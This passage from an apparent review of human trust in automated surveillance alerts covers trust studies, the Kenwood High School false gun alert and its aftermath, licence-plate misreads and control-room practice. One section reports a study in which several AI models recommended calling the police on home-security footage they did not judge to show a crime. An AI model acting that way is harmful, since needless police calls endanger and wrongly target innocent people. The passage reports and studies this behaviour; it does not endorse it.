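Wrong advice lowered trust roughly two to four times as much as right advice raised it. People also lost more trust when wrong advice led them to give up a right answer than when they ignored it, even though the software had made the same kind of mistake. Right advice raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong, presumably because they had learned something from it.

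By the end of the last trial, these small changes had brought average trust to 57 with the software that was right 70% of the time, 74 with the 80% software and 82 with the 90% software.

Trust might develop differently in a control room, where the feedback operators get depends on how they respond to an alert. Participants in the memory task gained some trust even when they rejected correct advice, because they learned from the feedback that they had been wrong. An operator who dismisses a correct alert may never find out that it was correct. If she sends a guard to a scene where she saw nothing wrong, the guard will usually report a false alarm. Her conflicts with the software would then give her far more reasons to lose trust in it than to regain it.

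### Three patterns of trust

Averages hide large differences between people. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) gave 130 people the drone task that Schuler used. Participants steered and could switch to photographs to check for a threat. The threat detector was right on 62% to 70% of the 100 trials, depending on the group. Participants got feedback and rated their trust after every trial.

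Chung and Yang compared each person's ratings with a model in which trust depends on a running tally of the detector's successes and failures:

predicted trust = (a + s × successes) / (a + s × successes + b + f × failures)

Here a and b are the good and bad expectations a person starts with, and s and f are the weights the person gives to each success and each failure. The researchers then sorted people by their average trust and by how closely they followed the model.

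Ninety-one people counted as Bayesian decision makers because their trust was fairly high and changed gradually, as the model predicts. Another 25 were disbelievers, whose trust stayed very low. The other 14 were oscillators, whose trust swung widely in ways the model could not predict.

The disbelievers seem to have distrusted the detector from the start. With their group's average values, the model gives a starting trust of about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 for the Bayesian decision makers. Disbelievers also gave a failure about 15 times the weight of a success, so good performance did little to change their minds.

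| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the detector unchecked | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Cross-checked | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Final trust (out of 5) | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Final self-confidence (out of 7) | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Detection points (out of 500) | 387 | 402 | 375 |
| Total points (out of 1,500) | 1,082 | 963 | 1,087 |

Distrust was associated with more checking. Disbelievers looked at the photographs in 78% of trials, but they did not detect threats significantly better than the others. They scored lower overall than the Bayesian decision makers because they steered worse.

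But a log of choices would not have been enough to identify all three patterns, because oscillators and Bayesian decision makers followed and checked the detector at nearly the same rates, even though the oscillators' trust was much less steady. Behaviour also varied a lot within each group, so some people with fairly high trust must have checked almost everything.

The disbelievers' higher self-confidence may have led them to check for themselves, which would fit the older account of trust and self-confidence. But participants rated their confidence at the end, so looking at most of the photographs may have made the disbelievers more sure of their answers.

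Chung and Yang also tried to predict each person's pattern from a questionnaire. Disbelievers tended to expect less of automation and to score higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions. A model based on seven traits correctly classified 70% of a test group. Labelling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would have worked about as well, because 70% of all participants were in that category. An employer could not safely use such a questionnaire to decide which operators will distrust an alert system.

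### Separating trust from other reasons

Trust is only one influence on what people do, so each of the four answers has several possible explanations. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one factor and keep the others the same.

| Answer in a conflict | What it may show about trust | Other possible reasons | Comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | High trust | Low self-confidence, or high stakes if she is wrong | Same software and footage, but some operators first learn that their own readings are usually right |
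| Disagree | Low trust | High self-confidence, or serious harm from acting on a false alarm | Same footage and penalties, but software with a better or worse record |
| More information | Low trust | Cheap checking, high stakes or low self-confidence | Same software and footage, but a quick check for some operators and a slow one for others |
| Delegate | High trust | Heavy workload or low self-confidence | Same software, but a quiet shift and a busy one |

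If missing an incident becomes more serious, an operator should accept more alerts and fewer silences. If she comes to trust the software more in general, she should accept more of both. The software's record has to stay the same during this comparison, because an operator who discovers that it misses incidents will also accept fewer silences.

The effort of checking can completely change an operator's responses even when her trust in the software stays the same. In the worked example, an operator who knew exactly how accurate the software was would check every conflict if a second look took little effort and none if it took too much. Someone reading her log might conclude that she had become complacent.

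Workload can have a similar effect. If an operator opens every alert on a quiet morning but forwards most alerts unopened on a busy night, her trust probably hasn't changed. Asking her to rate her trust at both times would help settle this. If her ratings stay the same while she forwards more alerts unopened, workload is the better explanation.

These comparisons work best when people can give all four answers, but none of the studies reviewed here offered all four to people watching surveillance video. Chiatti and colleagues used everyday videos and offered only three choices, all about an imagined task. The satellite and search-and-rescue experiments came closer because participants could look at further evidence and then agree or disagree, and could also leave a classification unreviewed or accept a flight path without reading it, which is much like delegating. Neither experiment recorded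 what participants thought before they saw the software's output, so the researchers could not tell whether a participant who agreed with it had changed their mind.

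## Alerts in schools, stations and police work

In most of the experiments so far, one person received the software's output and responded to it alone. In schools and police departments, an alert usually passes through several people. Each can accept the previous person's decision, overrule it, look again or forward the message. One person's correct decision may have no effect if the next person never hears of it, as happened at a high school near Baltimore in October 2025.

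### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while he and friends waited for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert, a program that looks for guns in video, was monitoring the school's cameras. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, staff at the company that makes the program review possible gun detections before the school's security staff see them.

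Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) sets out the timeline and the rules for handling alerts. Trained staff in the Department of School Safety validate or cancel each alert and notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
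| 7:04 p.m. | The software issued an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The head of school safety, a safety manager and a school-safety liaison with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, who called the local police precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

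Allen told WMAR that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

In a statement quoted by The Independent, the company said that its staff had verified the image and forwarded it within seconds, that the event was marked as resolved moments later, and that the system "operated as designed". The review caught the false alarm within two minutes. But cancelling the alert closed it only in the software, and the principal contacted the police separately.

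Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the principal didn't know about the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reported in November 2025 that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone using a phone could overlook the cancellation message when zooming in on the student's hand. The principal noticed the message only after trying to contact safety staff and learning from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

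The principal tried to get more information, which is usually the best response to a doubtful alert, but enlarging the image only gave a closer view of the same evidence. The principal missed the message containing the most useful new information, the judgment of three trained reviewers.

A rough calculation shows how much the cancellation message should lower a principal's estimate of the chance that a gun is real. The school system's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. The calculation assumes that one alert in 100 shows a real gun, that a principal recognises 80% of real guns and mistakes 10% of harmless objects for guns, and that the reviewers cancel 95% of false alarms and 5% of correct alerts. If the principal's errors are independent of the reviewers', a principal who thinks the image shows a gun should put the chance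 at 7.5% without knowing of the cancellation, and at 0.4% after reading it.

With the 2% threshold from the earlier example, the principal should call the police in the first case but not the second. That threshold may be wrong for a school, since a missed gun could lead to many deaths and a needless armed response could also get someone killed. Still, the principal's mistake looks more like a reasonable decision made without the most important fact than like blind trust in software.

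The report also changed as it passed from one person to the next. By 7:23 the police were responding to a suspicious person with a weapon, with no mention that software had raised the alarm or that reviewers had rejected it. Officers who hear only that description can't take into account the software's record of false alarms.

The school system told investigators that administrators, principals and assistant principals had received in-person training before the software went live, but it provided no attendance logs, so the Inspector General could not verify this. The report found that there had been only a few meetings about the alert system and no individual training. It recommended that the safety office review how many people receive alerts, that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that executive staff and the police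 train on the alert procedures twice a year. The school system agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November.

### What the lawsuit alleges

Allen and three other current and former students sued in November 2026. The defendants are the school district, the police department and the software company, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* (2026). The complaint accuses school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", according to Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

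In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers allege that the company's reviewers missed the error, and that the principal later sent the school resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. The officer then allegedly forwarded the screenshot to the county police. If true, this would help explain why people kept passing on the alert after it was cancelled, because the screenshot would not have shown the cancellation.

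The lawyers' press release, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), adds that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. Fewer than 1% of the other alerts needed the police. If high-scoring alerts were no more accurate than the rest, anyone who read the 90% as the chance that the alert was correct would have been badly misled. High-scoring alerts may be correct more often, but only the school system's records of past alerts and their scores could show how much more often.

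The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

### A check that works: licence plates in Roseville

Police in Roseville, California, also receive mostly false alerts, but theirs are much easier to check. The town's cameras read licence plates and flag vehicles listed as stolen or used in a felony. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong 71%* (2026) reports that police reviewed 1,427 flags from about two years and found that 71% were misread plates. That is roughly 1,000 misreadings, or between one and two a day.

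None of the mistaken alerts in Roseville led to a traffic stop, because the town requires officers to verify every alert, which California law does not. Flock, which supplies the cameras, blamed the errors on the town's unusual set-up. Roseville photographs vehicles only from behind to avoid recording drivers' faces, and Flock says this makes the cameras less accurate.

Many of the errors were probably not independent. The cameras misread one driver's plate at least six times, each time reading a 9 as an 8, and a police supervisor joked about having memorised the plate. An officer who remembers it can quickly dismiss the next flag on it and still take other flags seriously, which is more useful than the general distrust behind the cry-wolf effect.

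Verification works well for license plate alerts because an officer can spot a misread by comparing the photograph with the number the software reported. At Kenwood, the reviewers had to decide what a student was holding, and a closer look at a single image might not have settled it.

Comparing an alert with the photograph doesn't catch every false alert, however. TechSpot also describes an audit in Los Angeles, where police pulled over 161 innocent people in two months after alerts from plate readers. One of the main causes was outdated or inaccurate data from other jurisdictions. If an owner has recovered a stolen car but the police database still lists it as stolen, the alert will be wrong even if the camera reads the plate correctly. To catch that error, an officer has to check the listing with the agency that entered it.

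For the same reason, a correctly read plate doesn't mean a correct alert. At most 29% of Roseville's flags were correct, and the true share was lower if any of the listings were out of date. The figures also leave out misses. If a camera misreads a 9 as an 8 on a stolen car's plate, it may raise no alert, and officers who verify only alerts will never see the mistake.

### Too many alerts to answer at Willesden Green

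When nobody has time to check every alert, managers may let the software close some of them. Transport for London tested software on the cameras at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. According to documents the agency released to WIRED, the software raised more than 44,000 alerts and sent about 19,000 of them to station staff in real time. Some alerts were plainly wrong, such as those that flagged children following their parents through the ticket gates as possible fare dodgers.

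Staff were supposed to respond to alerts about fare evasion, but there were more than 300 on some days, so Transport for London set the system to acknowledge them automatically. This was a reasonable way to save staff time, because a missed fare costs little. It also means that an alert marked "acknowledged" in the system's log doesn't show that anyone agreed with it or even saw it.

### What operators choose to watch and pass on

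Operators also decide which events reach the police. Piza and Moton used observations from a police camera project in Newark, New Jersey, to study how long operators watched a target and whether they reported what they saw. The factors that influenced these decisions included whether the target was already a suspect, whether the camera covered a commercial area, whether something blocked its view, and the operator's rank and gender. The influence of rank and gender suggests that a report depends partly on who is watching, but operators of different ranks may have watched different scenes, so it doesn't prove that they would disagree about the same footage.

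Urtasun examines such choices more closely in a chapter of *States of Surveillance*, edited by Avis, Marciniak and Sapignoli (2025). He observed the municipal control room in Ensenada, an Argentine city of about 60,000 people, between 2017 and 2019 and interviewed operators, police and other staff. The room had eight workstations, each showing about 15 cameras. Shifts lasted twelve hours, and some operators spent long stretches talking without watching their screens.

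Operators had so many images to watch, and so little was happening in them, that they used emergency calls and police radio to decide where to look. They also spent much of their time watching what Urtasun calls the "usual suspects", young men from poor neighbourhoods standing around on the street. Operators zoomed in on them, looked for signs of drugs or alcohol and followed them from camera to camera. Operators who thought the young men were planning something called the police, even on very weak evidence.

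Records from such a room would be a poor standard for judging software. If operators watch young men most closely, they will record a larger share of young men's offences than of everyone else's. Software trained on those records might learn the same bias, and its alerts would then often match the operators' judgments for that reason.

Operators did not always agree with the police about who was suspicious. Most were civilians who supported the city's centre-left government, and they sometimes accused the police officers in the room of treating young people from poor areas unfairly. Operators and officers could see the same screens, so sharper images would not have ended these arguments.

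### "We can already recognise everyone"

In April 2019, the city of Buenos Aires began using software to compare the faces of subway passengers with a national list of people wanted by the courts. Ensenada had no such software, but operators in its control room debated whether they wanted it. Urtasun therefore recorded opinions about imagined alerts, and operators might respond differently to real ones.

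One police officer in the room was enthusiastic and said that in China the cameras did everything. Some operators thought the software could save them hours of searching old footage. But many were sceptical. One called it useless because "we can already recognise everyone", and others pointed out that police would take more than seven minutes to reach a person the software had matched. Early figures from Buenos Aires gave the sceptics some support, since police there managed to intervene in only 45% of matches.

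Ensenada's operators often knew the people on their screens, or knew someone who did. The software would lack this information, which could give operators a good reason to overrule a false match. But nobody tested how often they recognized people correctly, and some of what they believed about people came from gossip. Nor did personal knowledge guarantee careful surveillance, since operators also used the cameras to follow friends and relatives for fun.

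The operators' strongest objections were about power rather than accuracy. Some feared that the authorities would use face recognition to record who attended demonstrations. Operators also valued their freedom to judge what a situation called for, and they regarded their own surveillance as less invasive and more accountable than the software's. An operator with these views might ignore a match she believed was correct, because she thought the person should be left alone. A researcher who saw only her decision could mistake it for distrust of the software's accuracy.

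### When "suspicious" has no agreed answer

An alert for a gun or a licence plate is either right or wrong, even if the image is too blurred to tell which. But whether behaviour is "suspicious" is partly a judgment about what deserves attention. Two people can agree that a man stood by a door for six minutes and still disagree about whether anyone should question him.

Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) separated these questions in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, a study of 928 home-security videos. Two paid annotators described each video, including the person's activity, gender and skin tone, and whether it was day or night. If they disagreed on any question, a third annotator joined them and the researchers used the majority answer. The first two disagreed in 40% of cases, although some disagreements must have been about appearance rather than behaviour.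 By these labels, 39% of the videos showed a theft or a break-in.

The researchers then asked three of the most advanced AI models at the time whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. They treated the first question as factual but wrote that the second had "no ground truth".

| Model | Said a crime was happening | Said to call the police |
|---|---|---|
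| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 44% |

These shares exclude GPT-4's frequent refusals to answer but include many responses from the other two models that were neither yes nor no. In one video, a person waited at a front door and looked through some papers. GPT-4 answered that there was no crime but recommended calling the police in case the person was stealing mail.

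These models are now old, and newer ones may give different results. The distinction still matters for any software that flags suspicious behaviour, because an alert may combine a description of the scene with a rule about when to act. An operator who disagrees may be disputing the description, for example by saying that the man is reading his own letters. Or she may dispute the rule because she thinks reading letters at a door is no reason to call the police, and footage from a second camera would not show whether she is right.

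The share of correct alerts has no fixed value without an agreed rule for what counts as correct. Suppose software flags 100 people for loitering. If one supervisor thinks 40 of them deserved a visit from a guard and another thinks only 15 did, the software's predictive value is 40% by the first standard and 15% by the second. The scores for correct switching and correct holding would also depend on the standard used.

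A guard's visit doesn't always show whether an alert was right. If a man leaves when the guard arrives, one operator may conclude that the alert prevented a theft and another that it drove away someone waiting for a friend. Researchers can label such cases by majority vote, but this hides the disagreement.

Managers can reduce the problem by writing narrower rules. For example, an operator can check whether a person has stood within two metres of the staff door for five minutes. Managers can set a policy in advance on whether such a person warrants a visit, and they can change that policy and defend it in public. It would also help if operators recorded what they saw separately from what they thought should happen. A supervisor could then tell whether a rejected alert was a reason to improve the software or the rule.

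### Who may cancel an alert

At Kenwood, the reviewers had the authority to cancel the alert, but cancelling it didn't stop someone else from taking it to the police. Whether this is a flaw depends on how often reviewers are wrong. Letting others question a cancellation makes it harder for one careless reviewer to dismiss a real gun, but if anyone can override it, people will keep reviving false alarms that reviewers have already cancelled.

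To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that ten of 1,000 alerts are for real guns, and that each reviewer cancels 5% of the real alerts and validates 5% of the false ones. Assume again that reviewers' errors are independent.

| Rule | Real guns cancelled | Needless calls to the police |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.5 | 50 |
| Either of two reviewers can cancel | 1.0 | 2 |
| Two reviewers must agree to cancel | 0.03 | 97 |

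If a missed gun is less than 99 times as bad as a needless call, either reviewer should be able to cancel the alert. Above that, both should have to agree to cancel it. Real reviewers look at the same image and will often make the same mistake, so a second reviewer would change these numbers less than the table shows.

Sending alerts to many people can undo the effect of any such rule. If 15 people each have a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless object for a gun, and any of them can call the police, the chance of at least one mistaken call is 54%. The chance would be lower if recipients tended to make the same mistakes or if some never opened the message. Even so, the calculation supports the Inspector General's recommendation to review how many people receive alerts.

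The number of recipients matters less if everyone who sees an alert also sees its status. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. It also wants dispatchers to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert, and designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. These proposals come from one side in a lawsuit, but the first two would address the gap in the school system's own timeline. They would work only if a caller reporting a suspicious person mentioned the alert, so that the dispatcher could link the call to it.

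### Whether anyone reviews silence

All of Kenwood's reviewers started work only when the software raised an alert. The finding that fewer than 1% of alerts needed the police is therefore evidence about false alarms, but not about guns that the cameras recorded and the software missed.

Checking a random sample of footage would rarely reveal such misses. In the worked example, two of the 933 clips that drew no alert contained an incident. A supervisor who reviewed 100 of those clips at random would have about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the two. Searching the footage after someone reports an incident is more efficient, but it requires that the recording still exists. Ensenada kept its video for at least a month, so if a theft was reported after a week, a supervisor could still check what the software or the operator had missed.

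### What the log should record

Ensenada's system recorded every camera movement, and a supervisor wrote relevant events in a logbook. Managers could use the camera records to check operators' work. But such records show only where an operator pointed the camera, so managers can't tell from them whether she noticed an event and decided not to report it.

When an alert passes through several people, a useful log would record who opened it, what each person decided, and when each of them saw a cancellation. It would also need to include phone calls and forwarded images. According to the school system's timeline, no further action took place in the Omnilert system after the cancellation at 7:06, so anyone who read only the software's record of that evening would find a false alarm that trained staff had corrected within two minutes.
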